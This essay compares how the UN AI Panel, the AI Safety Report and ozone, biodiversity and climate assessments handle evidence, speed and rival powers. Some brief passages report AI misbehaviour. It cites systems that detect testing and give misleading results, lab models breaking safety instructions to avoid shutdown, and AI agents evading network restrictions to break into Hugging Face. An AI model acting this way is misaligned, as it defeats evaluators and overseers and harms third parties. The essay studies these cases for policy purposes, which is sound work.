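Jackson and colleagues argue that better estimates of AI risk will depend on independent evaluation and on "tiered disclosure", in which different readers get different levels of detail. For the UN AI Panel, this could mean that two or three members read the full version of a review in confidence and tell their colleagues whether the evidence supports the public conclusions. Those members could not work for a competing AI company, and the panel would need to publish declarations of interest, which it does not currently do.

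### What could serve as independent measurement

Government testing institutes are the most obvious candidates for independent measurement. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, employs its own technical staff and tests leading models, sometimes before release. Government testers can also handle secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a university could not. However, they have mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and a government that wants its AI industry to succeed also has an interest in the results. It would help if two institutes in different countries tested the same model separately and published their methods, as the two ozone networks do. The British and American institutes have already tested some models jointly.

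Testing AI systems also has a limit with no parallel in ozone science, where CFC-11 behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Evidence from ordinary use is therefore important, and companies hold most of it.

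Evaluators who work inside companies can study unreleased models, read the monitoring records and ask staff what went wrong. To count as independent, they would need to choose for themselves what to examine and to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. The company could still ask to remove specific details, but someone else should decide on disputed redactions. A legal right of access would prevent a company from ending their access after a bad review.

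Incident reporting would add evidence that is not fully under companies' control, because some victims are outside the company responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and reasons to publish them. Its position was similar to that of the Gosan station, which was downwind of the emissions source. However, only OpenAI had direct knowledge of what the agents did on OpenAI's internal systems.

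The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. From 2027, California is due to publish an anonymised summary every year. The number of reports will be hard to interpret, because a company that monitors its systems well will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Aviation authorities have the same difficulty with confidential reports from pilots, and mainly use them to learn what kinds of things go wrong. That would also be the best way for an AI panel to use incident reports.

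AI companies could also follow the example of the CFC makers' survey by giving a trusted third party confidential figures on, for example, how much computing power they use for training and how many serious incidents they detect. The third party could then publish the totals. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a company might be able to subtract its own figures from the totals and guess its rivals'. The accountants also only had to count tonnes, whereas AI companies would first have to agree on what a "serious incident" is.

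Computing power is the best place to start because it can be measured in standard units and leaves traces that companies can't easily hide. Outsiders can estimate it from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images of data centres, then compare the result with the total that companies report. A large gap would give governments a reason to question the companies, although, as with HFC-23, it would not show which one had under-reported.

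## Keeping pace with new research

Governments can act too late even when the data are good, because it takes time for an event to produce evidence that scientists can use, for that evidence to get into an assessment, and for governments to decide what to do about it.

The illegal use of CFC-11 took much longer to detect than to act on. Emissions rose after 2012, but scientists did not publish the finding until May 2018, more than five years later. The parties to the Montreal Protocol responded that November. A faster reporting schedule would have saved a few months at most, whereas a monitoring station in the right place might have saved years.

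With AI, the first delay depends partly on when companies disclose what they know and partly on how many people are available to run the tests that an assessment panel would cite. METR tracks how long a task AI models can complete, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results may come some time after a model's release, or not at all, because it has limited capacity.

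### The ozone calendar

The parties to the Montreal Protocol chose the questions for the current four-year round in October 2023, and the three panels' reports are due by the end of 2026. A government that wanted a full answer in 2023 has therefore had to wait more than three years.

A four-year gap between ozone assessments is tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly. Sunlight destroys only about 7 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air in four years, so a delegate who relies on a four-year-old estimate of the amount will be only slightly wrong.

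Industry changes faster, so TEAP also writes a progress report every year, in time for the parties' annual meeting. EEAP publishes short updates between its full assessments.

The parties can ask TEAP for a task force on questions that can't wait for the next round. After the CFC-11 decision in November 2018, a TEAP task force gave the parties a preliminary report by mid-2019 and a final one that autumn. SAP's full report on the emissions came out in 2021. TEAP could ask people who knew the foam industry why a factory might want CFC-11, but SAP needed more air samples to find out whether emissions were falling.

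The faster reports get less outside review. SAP's four-year reports go through outside peer review, while TEAP's yearly reports rely mainly on the panel's own committees and on delegates' questions afterwards. TEAP's process works reasonably well because the same experts return every year and can correct a mistake in the next report.

### What the IPBES fast track leaves out

A full IPBES assessment takes about three years. Governments approved the scope of the global assessment in February 2016 and its summary in May 2019. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which at least allows extensive review of drafts.

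IPBES also has a fast track, which it used for the pollination assessment. That assessment took 26 months from approval of its scope to approval of its summary. IPBES saved time mainly at the start, by skipping the separate scoping document and the wait for a later session to approve it. The assessment still went through the written reviews and an approval session.

IPBES later used the fast track for an assessment of how businesses affect and depend on biodiversity. The assessment had about two years for writing and review, and governments approved the summary in Manchester in February 2026.

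Two years is fast for IPBES, but new studies can still make an assessment out of date. In February 2016 the pollination assessment called the evidence on neonicotinoids and honeybee colonies "unresolved". In 2017 Ben Woodcock and colleagues published a large field experiment in three countries, which found harm to honeybees in Hungary and the United Kingdom but not in Germany. A study like this could help explain why earlier results had conflicted. IPBES doesn't follow its thematic assessments with yearly updates, so a minister reading the report in 2018 would have found nothing about the experiment.

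Even if the UN AI Panel copied the fast track, a report could still take two years, because the fast track shortens the preparation but keeps the reviews. The members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They could therefore finish one such assessment and perhaps start another.

### The AI Safety Report's updates

The AI Safety Report has come out more often over time. The UK government published the interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. A short "key update" on new capabilities and their implications for risk followed in October 2025, and another on technical safeguards and how companies manage risk came out in November. The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

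The first full report had shown why updates were necessary. Its text was finished in early December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a signed chair's note about the results and left the chapters as they were.

The chair's short note was a good solution because readers could see that it came from one person and was newer than the rest. However, it received much less review than the full editions, which go to the advisers nominated by governments. The 2026 edition also had reviewers from civil-society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

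Each key update covers only a few subjects, so a reviewer can read it in an afternoon, and the next full edition can correct any mistakes. Each full edition builds on the one before, so returning reviewers can concentrate on what has changed, whereas reviewers of a new IPBES assessment usually have to start from the beginning.

### The UN AI Panel's first nine months

The UN AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, 120 days later. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for that month. In the launch press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) instead called the report initial work and promised the first comprehensive one for 2027.

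The more modest title was fair to readers, since the text seems to have had no outside peer review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised to keep updating the report during the year, because the field moves so fast that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. That is hardly enough time for a small ministry to read the report and consult its own experts. The ozone parties, by contrast, get their panels' main reports by the end of one year and consider them during the next.

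The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the incident examined in the brief took place between May and July, so neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have fully disclosed it before July. The brief therefore came out less than 12 weeks after any full disclosure. METR published its own investigation in August, which left the panel three to seven weeks to use it.

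This was quick for a group of 40 people who mostly meet online. The agents had been getting around network restrictions since as early as May, but outsiders had to wait for the companies to tell them, so the panel could do little about the earlier delay.

The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version". This normally means that the UN's editors have not yet corrected the text, so readers can't tell from the label whether outside scientists have checked it. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel promises to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below, so it could answer criticism of the brief's wording without hiding what it first wrote.

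The second brief was prompted by a meeting rather than an incident. The panel released it in November, just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados on the 23rd. It covers how countries can build up their ability to use AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports its main conclusion, that countries can also use existing systems or adapt openly available models. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, adds that AI applications for specific tasks already have documented benefits in health and agriculture.

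Much of this brief should stay useful longer than the first. The panel advises countries to invest in data, skills and institutions, and a ministry reading that advice in 2028 will probably still find it sensible. But findings about what the most advanced agents can do may be out of date within months.

### How far AI moves while a report is in preparation

The panel's own figures give a rough idea of how fast such findings age. It puts the doubling time for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete at four to seven months. The number of doublings during a reporting cycle is the length of the cycle divided by the doubling time:

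doublings = months in the cycle ÷ months per doubling

The last column applies these doublings in task length to a system that could complete a one-hour task when the authors started work.

| Length of cycle | Doublings | Growth in task length | A one-hour task becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-month brief | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 73 to 85 minutes |
| One-year report | 1.7 to 3 | 3.3 to 8 times | 3.3 to 8 hours |
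| Three-year cycle, as at IPBES | 5.1 to 9 | 35 to 512 times | About one to 13 working weeks |
| Four-year cycle, as for ozone | 6.9 to 12 | 116 to 4,096 times | About three working weeks to two working years |

A brief written in two months is only slightly out of date when it appears. An annual report that gives a figure from the start of its drafting will be wrong by a factor of at least three. Over three or four years, even a forecast becomes useless, because it could range from a few weeks of work to two years, depending on whether the doubling time is seven months or four.

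The four-to-seven-month range agrees with most of the estimates that METR (2026) published in January. METR found that task length had doubled every 196 days (about six and a half months) since 2019 and every 131 days (just over four months) since 2023. But it also found a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. At that rate, task length would double about four times in a year, growing 17-fold. The panel's range may therefore understate the recent pace of progress.

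METR released a further update on 20 November 2026 that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update as evidence of rapid improvement that is also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

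### What the doubling time does not measure

METR's "time horizon" is easy to misread. It is the estimated task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. A model with a one-hour horizon will therefore also fail at many one-hour tasks, and an employer or a hospital would usually want a much higher success rate.

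The tasks mostly involve software and research engineering, and a computer can check many of the answers. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. In one test in the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

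The horizons are also uncertain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the other 26 would take them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, tested how much this matters by allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rates in the table are therefore more reliable than any statement that AI can now do a task of a particular length. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too, but this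 remains untested.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. Naam compared the benchmark trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He converted recent models' scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style task lengths, at a success rate of 80 per cent. The resulting lengths were 33 times those implied by OpenAI's figures and 41 times those implied by Google's.

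A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At the panel's rate of progress, AI would need 20 to 35 months to close that gap, which is about as long as an IPBES assessment takes. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case closing it would take longer. The comparison is weaker because it relies on a conversion from one index to another, not on METR's direct measurements. But it is still a good reason to print benchmark and workplace results side by side.

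The length of the tasks a model can do also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful, and the harm depends on its safeguards. A minister can use the doubling time for task length to judge how soon a report will need updating, but not to decide which new law is necessary.

### The evidence dilemma

In the panel's "evidence dilemma," policymakers may restrict something harmless or require a safeguard that doesn't work if they act early on thin evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, they may not learn what to do until it is too late.

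Loss of control is a good example. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on laboratory tests in which AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A sceptical minister could reasonably have replied that people had set up those tests and that nothing similar had happened in a real company. In September the panel could point to a real case, but only after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bengio emphasised in the press release that this had occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory".

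Faster reports solve only part of this problem, because much of the delay occurs before there is any evidence to report. The panel lists several reasons why AI is difficult to measure. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can no longer show which of the best models is more capable. On one test of advanced science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent by spring 2026.

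The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three responses. Researchers can build tests in which a model carries out a task in a changing environment, although few organisations have paid for enough of them. They can study what happens inside a model, if its developer gives them access. They can also track how systems behave after release, but developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. All three would shorten the delay between an event and the evidence about it, but they depend on money or access that the panel doesn't control.

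The panel does control which evidence it accepts. An emphasis on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information held by companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It can also delay the use of public results. METR released its original doubling-time result in March 2025, while the panel's reference list dates the conference version to 2026. A panel that accepted only the conference version would have ignored one of the most useful measurements in the field for months, during which the task length may have doubled once or twice.

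The panel does not apply such a rule, and its references include many preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) and documents from AI companies. This is sensible, but early estimates can change a lot. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. An assessment that publishes new results therefore needs a way to correct them.

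### What speed costs in review

Versioned updates let an assessment keep pace with new research. A panel publishes a dated text, keeps the old versions available and revises the text when new evidence or criticism arrives. In their Oxford white paper, Morse and colleagues proposed something similar for the UN panel. Its experts would issue half-yearly and occasional reports as drafts, then finalise them after wider consultation.

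When an assessment is published in successive versions, much of the review happens after publication. More people can take part, including critics whom the authors would not have thought to invite, but mistakes circulate until they are corrected. A newspaper that quotes the first version is unlikely to report later corrections. Authors can limit the damage by listing what they changed and why, since few readers will compare long documents line by line.

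A standing team can also save time. The members of TEAP's committees already know the subject and each other when a question arrives, so a task force can start work almost at once. The UN AI Panel's seven working groups could play the same role. But the same people keep returning to their own earlier conclusions, and they may be slow to notice a mistake they all made. A standing team therefore needs outside reviewers, ideally including some new ones each time. It also needs steady funding, which the UN panel doesn't have.

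Briefs that respond to an event are the fastest option and the hardest to review well. The evidence comes largely from the organisations involved, new facts are still emerging, and the few outside experts who understand the case may be investigating it themselves. Events are also a poor guide to what matters most, because gradual changes, such as the slow decline of entry-level jobs in an occupation, don't prompt a brief the way a break-in at a well-known company does. The annual report has to cover those changes.

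AI research moves quickly, but there is still time for a short outside review. If the panel had given five outside experts two weeks to review its September brief, hardly any finding would have become outdated, because at the panel's own doubling times the length of task that AI can complete grows by only about 5 to 8 per cent in two weeks. A reviewer might well have questioned the statement that agents "willingly" took a risk. The panel would have missed the week when world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, and the brief would have lost significant attention, but that is not a scientific reason to skip review.

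Two eight-week rounds of comments, however, would add almost four months, enough time for the task length to grow by 44 to 89 per cent. That would be too slow for a brief on a recent incident, but it would suit the 2027 report's chapters on languages, education or the environment, where the evidence goes out of date more slowly. The panel could send those chapters out for comment early, then review the chapter on AI capabilities last and more briefly, with a date beside every important number.

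## Taking part across rival powers

A quick and well-reviewed report does little good if the governments it concerns no longer take part in the body that wrote it. Taking part can mean that a government joins the body, that its scientists contribute to the work, or that its officials accept the findings, and any one of these can happen without the others.

The United States was still a member of the IPCC when it helped stop the Katowice climate conference from welcoming the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. American academics attended the IPBES session in Manchester in February 2026, a month after their government announced that it was leaving the panel. In 1989 China and India raised little objection to the science of ozone loss, but they stayed outside the Montreal Protocol until richer countries agreed to pay some of their costs.

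### Rival ozone reports on either side of the Atlantic

In the 1970s, governments relied on their own national ozone assessments. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. The Academy revised this figure as chemists improved their measurements, raising it to about 16 per cent in 1979, then lowering it to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984. The British Department of the Environment published reports in 1976 and 1979. The American and British reports of 1979 gave similar estimates of the loss, but the American report advised against waiting for more evidence, while the British report considered the science too uncertain to justify strict controls.

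The two sides had also adopted different policies. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1980 the European Community froze its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 and asked for a 30 per cent cut in their use in spray cans. European factories had plenty of spare capacity, so they could increase production for years without breaking the freeze. When treaty negotiations began, each side proposed what it had already done at home, with the United States and its partners coming to favour a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans and the Community favouring a worldwide cap on capacity.

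More national reports could not settle this dispute. A British official could cite the falling American estimates as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, and an American could reply that Britain was protecting its chemical industry. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans in turn suspected the United States of commercial motives.

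Robert Watson, a scientist at NASA, organised a single international assessment to replace the competing ones. Its sponsors were NASA, two other US agencies, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, and the sponsors published the result in three volumes in 1986. According to Benedick, the scientists calculated that if emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 continued at their 1980 rate, average ozone would fall by about 9 per cent in the second half of the twenty-first century.

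European institutions had helped pay for this assessment and European scientists had helped write it, so European governments could not easily dismiss it as American. The negotiators could start from one set of findings and argue about what to do. UNEP used the same method in April 1987, when it brought modellers from several countries to Würzburg in West Germany to compare their results. They agreed that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would leave a serious risk to the ozone layer. This weakened the European Community's case for a treaty limited to those two chemicals, and the final text covered five CFCs and three halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers).

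The joint assessment was only one of several reasons for the agreement. The ozone hole had alarmed the public, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it could accept international limits. The Community kept bargaining for weaker cuts even after both sides agreed on the science. The two sides were also allies, and their scientists already worked together on a subject with little military secrecy. Their dispute was therefore mild compared with the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

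### What brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol

China and India did not sign the protocol in 1987. Both used very little CFC per person, planned to put refrigerators in many more homes, and could point out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage.

The negotiators had already offered developing countries a grace period, during which, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains, they could increase their use before taking on commitments. The grace period lasted ten years, and the limit was 0.3 kilograms per person a year. A rough calculation shows why other governments cared so much about these two countries:

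0.3 kg × about 1.9 billion people in China and India ≈ 570,000 tonnes a year

That is about half the CFCs the world used in 1986. If China and India had stayed outside the treaty, even this limit would not have applied to them.

The grace period postponed the cost of switching to substitutes, but China and India wanted help to pay it. In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty. If a factory needs new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the Fund can pay for it, but not for an expansion the owner had planned anyway. The parties promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

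Developing countries also got an equal say in how the Fund spends its money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. The treaty also penalized countries outside it by restricting trade in CFCs with them. A better scientific report would have been a poor substitute for the money, the equal say or the trade restrictions.

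TEAP's experts still play an important part in this bargain because they estimate how much money the Fund needs. In July 2026 the United States complained that TEAP was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist", and both it and Australia noted that the previous round of funding had far exceeded what developing countries needed. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the funding to match TEAP's estimate.

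TEAP's later estimate for 2027 to 2029 was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties met in Kigali that November and settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds. The total is 41 to 57 per cent of TEAP's estimate. The unspent money gives the donors' argument some support, though it doesn't show that TEAP's new estimate was wrong. Governments that rejected the experts' figure still took part, questioned the experts in person and reached an agreement by the end of the week.

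### The American withdrawal from IPBES and the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that directed American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The Federal Register text, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists IPBES and the IPCC among them. Trump called it "contrary to the interests of the United States" to belong to these organisations, take part in them or support them, but gave no scientific objection to either panel. The list also includes the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose Red List IPBES drew on for its estimate of the number of threatened species, and the United Nations University, whose staff help the UN AI Panel with drafting.

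The United States had already largely stopped taking part in the IPCC. The administration had kept its delegation away from a meeting in China about the next assessment, stopped funding the panel and nominated no authors, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. The delegation included Katherine Calvin, a federal scientist who had been elected co-chair of one of the panel's three working groups. In response to Trump's announcement, the IPCC said that a formal withdrawal was unnecessary because participation is voluntary.

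IPBES lost money and people. Carbon Brief's *Cropped 11 February 2026* (2026) reports that the United States gave IPBES about $1.2 million in 2024, more than any other country, and nothing in 2025 up to October. Other governments more than made up the difference, and total contributions from countries rose by around $1.2 million. Britain raised its contribution from about $367,000 to more than $1.7 million, and the EU, which tends to pay for several years at once, gave about $2.7 million. The increase may not last. At the Manchester session, the chair, David Obura, asked for pledges and drew attention to the gap the United States had left, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

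Luthando Dziba, the head of the IPBES secretariat, thinks losing expertise is a bigger problem than losing money. Americans have led several IPBES assessments, and Dziba expects those who work for the government to find it harder to continue, though university scientists have more freedom. The United States sent no delegation to the Manchester meeting, a first in IPBES's history, but the business assessment that governments approved there was co-chaired by an American economist, Stephen Polasky. Pam McElwee of Rutgers University and others have looked for ways to fund Americans' work for the IPCC and plan to do the same for IPBES.

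In Carbon Brief's interview *Trump’s US exit from global nature panel ‘harms everybody’* (2026), Obura said that the US withdrawal did not affect the plenary itself and that the damage would come later, when a major economy did not act on the findings. There were still disputes at the session without the United States. The interviewers noted that some delegations had wanted to remove references to climate change from the business report.

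### Was the ozone treaty spared?

The list in Trump's memorandum includes the UN's climate treaty but omits the Montreal Protocol, its Multilateral Fund and UNEP. American delegates were therefore still taking part in the ozone treaty in July 2026, six months after the memorandum, when they criticised TEAP's estimates.

In mid-2025, however, Trump had asked Congress to cancel American funding for the protocol, as part of a plan to take back $437 million meant for international organisations (Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*). He also wrote in the January memorandum that the review of other organisations and treaties was still under way, so the protocol's omission does not guarantee that the United States will stay in it.

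The United States most likely treats the protocol and IPBES differently because the protocol is useful to American companies. Schonhardt notes that businesses and Republicans have supported it. American manufacturers sell refrigerants and equipment that comply with the treaty, and they could lose customers abroad if the country left. IPBES offers a government no comparable commercial benefit.

The United States left the biodiversity panel, whose summaries it had helped to approve, but stayed in the ozone treaty, where it could not edit the assessment panels' reports. The two institutions also differ in many other ways.

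### The vote on the UN AI Panel

The United States did not ask for a vote when the General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025, though it could have. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

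The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted against it with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Another 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote, so about 60 per cent of all member states actively supported the panel.

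The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the main positions:

- **The United States** called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.
- **China** supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building (helping countries to develop and use AI) as a "core issue".
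- **The Group of 77 and China**, for which Uruguay spoke, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance and regretted that anybody had called a vote.
- **The United Kingdom** urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.
- **Ukraine** supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, because of this expert's role at a state-owned bank and links to other Russian institutions.

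The United States objected to the UN's role, since the panel had not yet published anything to disagree with. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. She also said that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel may only assess evidence, so governments cede no authority to it. But Lovelace was also objecting to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, and the resolution that created the panel ties the two together.

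Britain and Ukraine raised problems that the panel or the UN could address. The panel could meet the British request by publishing its working methods. Ukraine's complaint was about one person. On the day it abstained, Ukraine also joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel. Better procedures would have done little to satisfy the United States, which wants AI governance kept out of the UN altogether.

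### Which governments backed the 2026 AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Report is independent of the UN, so a government that objects to the UN's role could still support it. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Bengio confirmed this, and equitablefutures noted it at the time in *Disappointed But Not Surprised*.

Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated advisers, including Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and several African and Latin American countries. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to fair access to computing power and data.

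Nominating an adviser is a limited form of support. The advisers gave only technical feedback, so China took part without accepting any finding. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* treats the American decision as a refusal to join the scientific consensus, which overstates what the other governments joined.

Many Americans still worked on the 2026 edition. Its writers include researchers at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and its industry reviewers include Meta, Microsoft and IBM as well as the leading American AI laboratories. From China, two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers, but none of the big Chinese AI developers is among the industry reviewers.

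| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government adviser on the 2026 AI Safety Report | No | Yes |
| Academics who worked on the report | Many | A few |
| Major AI developers among its reviewers | Several | None |
| Vote on the UN AI Panel's members | Against | In favour |
| Members of the UN AI Panel | Two | Two |

The American government stayed away, but American academics and companies helped with the science. The Chinese government took part in both assessments, but the companies that build China's most advanced models contributed little to the AI Safety Report. For an assessment of AI safety, the lack of input from these companies may be as harmful as the American government's absence, because companies hold much of the evidence about advanced models.

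### Responses since the panel's first report

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Her speech fell well short of accepting the panel's findings, but an American official was at the meeting where the panel presented them.

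Xinhua, China's official news agency, covered the first report neutrally. Its article *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A commentary from China's Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), was openly favourable. It praised the attention to developing countries and noted that the panel had recognised the importance of Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It also observed that most of the panel's donors were developed countries, and suggested further study of the politics of chip supply and export controls. Neither article is a Chinese government statement on the findings.

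Meanwhile, both powers have been building their own groups. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body proposed by China and provisionally based in Shanghai. Neither group is a scientific assessment, but each could easily commission one. If they did, each side would cite its own experts, as governments did over ozone in 1979.

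### Experts who serve in a personal capacity

Members who serve in a personal capacity can stay when their governments object. The two American members of the UN AI Panel, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor, took their seats even though their government had voted against the whole list of members. A panel of national delegates would probably have had no Americans.

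This protection depends on the expert's employer. Universities kept sending Americans to IPBES, but the administration could stop Calvin, a federal employee, from attending an IPCC meeting. To survive a change of government, a panel should therefore avoid relying on government scientists for its most important posts. The ozone panels have relied on them, with scientists from NASA and NOAA among SAP's co-chairs, and would be very vulnerable if the United States withdrew.

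Serving in a personal capacity does much less to reassure a rival. The Russian member, like the other 39, promised to take no instructions from any government, but Ukraine still saw a conflict of interest. Supporters also tend to treat members as representatives of their countries. The Fudan commentary describes the work of the two Chinese members as a reflection of "China's active engagement in UN multilateral AI governance", which is natural for a Chinese university to write but also the kind of sentence an American critic would quote. Published declarations of interests would help more than the promise, because a rival could check them.

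### American and Chinese co-authors

The 1986 ozone assessment suggests a more direct remedy, in which experts from the rival powers write the contested findings together. The UN AI Panel has members from the United States and China, but neither co-chair comes from either country. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. This rule could allow a US-China pair in future, since China counts as a developing country at the UN.

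Climate science offers a precedent. An American, Susan Solomon, and a Chinese scientist, Qin Dahe, co-chaired the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science of climate change. Both governments approved its summary, including the finding that humans had very likely caused most of the recent warming. At the Copenhagen climate conference two years later, the United States and China argued mainly about who should cut emissions and how to verify the cuts, rather than about the cause of the warming. Joint leadership may have helped keep the science out of that dispute, though IPCC reports with other pairs of chairs have had similar success.

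Western and Chinese scientists have also agreed on a limit for AI. At a private meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Bengio, Yao and Zhang signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. They chose to attend because they were already worried about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among experts selected by someone else.

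Co-authorship would be most valuable for findings that one of the two governments has reason to doubt. If the panel reported that an American model had behaved dangerously in tests, an American author who had examined the evidence could tell other Americans that it was sound. A Chinese author could do the same for a finding about Chinese models. Both authors would need to see the same evidence, but companies or export-control officials might not allow this. In that case, the panel should disclose which evidence only one author had seen.

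Giving the two co-chairs a veto over the text would be a mistake, because it would bring back the problem with consensus approval, and only two countries would benefit. A safer rule would be one like TEAP's, which lets a co-chair who disagrees publish a minority statement. The panel would also need a replacement ready in case a government prevented a co-chair from attending.

### Benefits for countries with little AI capacity

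Most governments want the UN's work on AI to help them build capacity, which a risk assessment alone cannot do. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. According to Fudan University, the UN counted 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Officials in those countries may see a report on the dangers of models that only a few companies can build as irrelevant to them.

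The panel's second thematic brief, on building AI capacity, gave these governments something they had asked for. Such work can increase the panel's legitimacy without taking much away from its work on safety, provided that different members do it. But the Multilateral Fund has given developing countries much more than advice. It paid for specific equipment, gave them half the votes and asked for a specific commitment in return. The UN AI Panel has no money to give and no treaty for countries to join. Even the Dialogue, where developing countries can question the panel, has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

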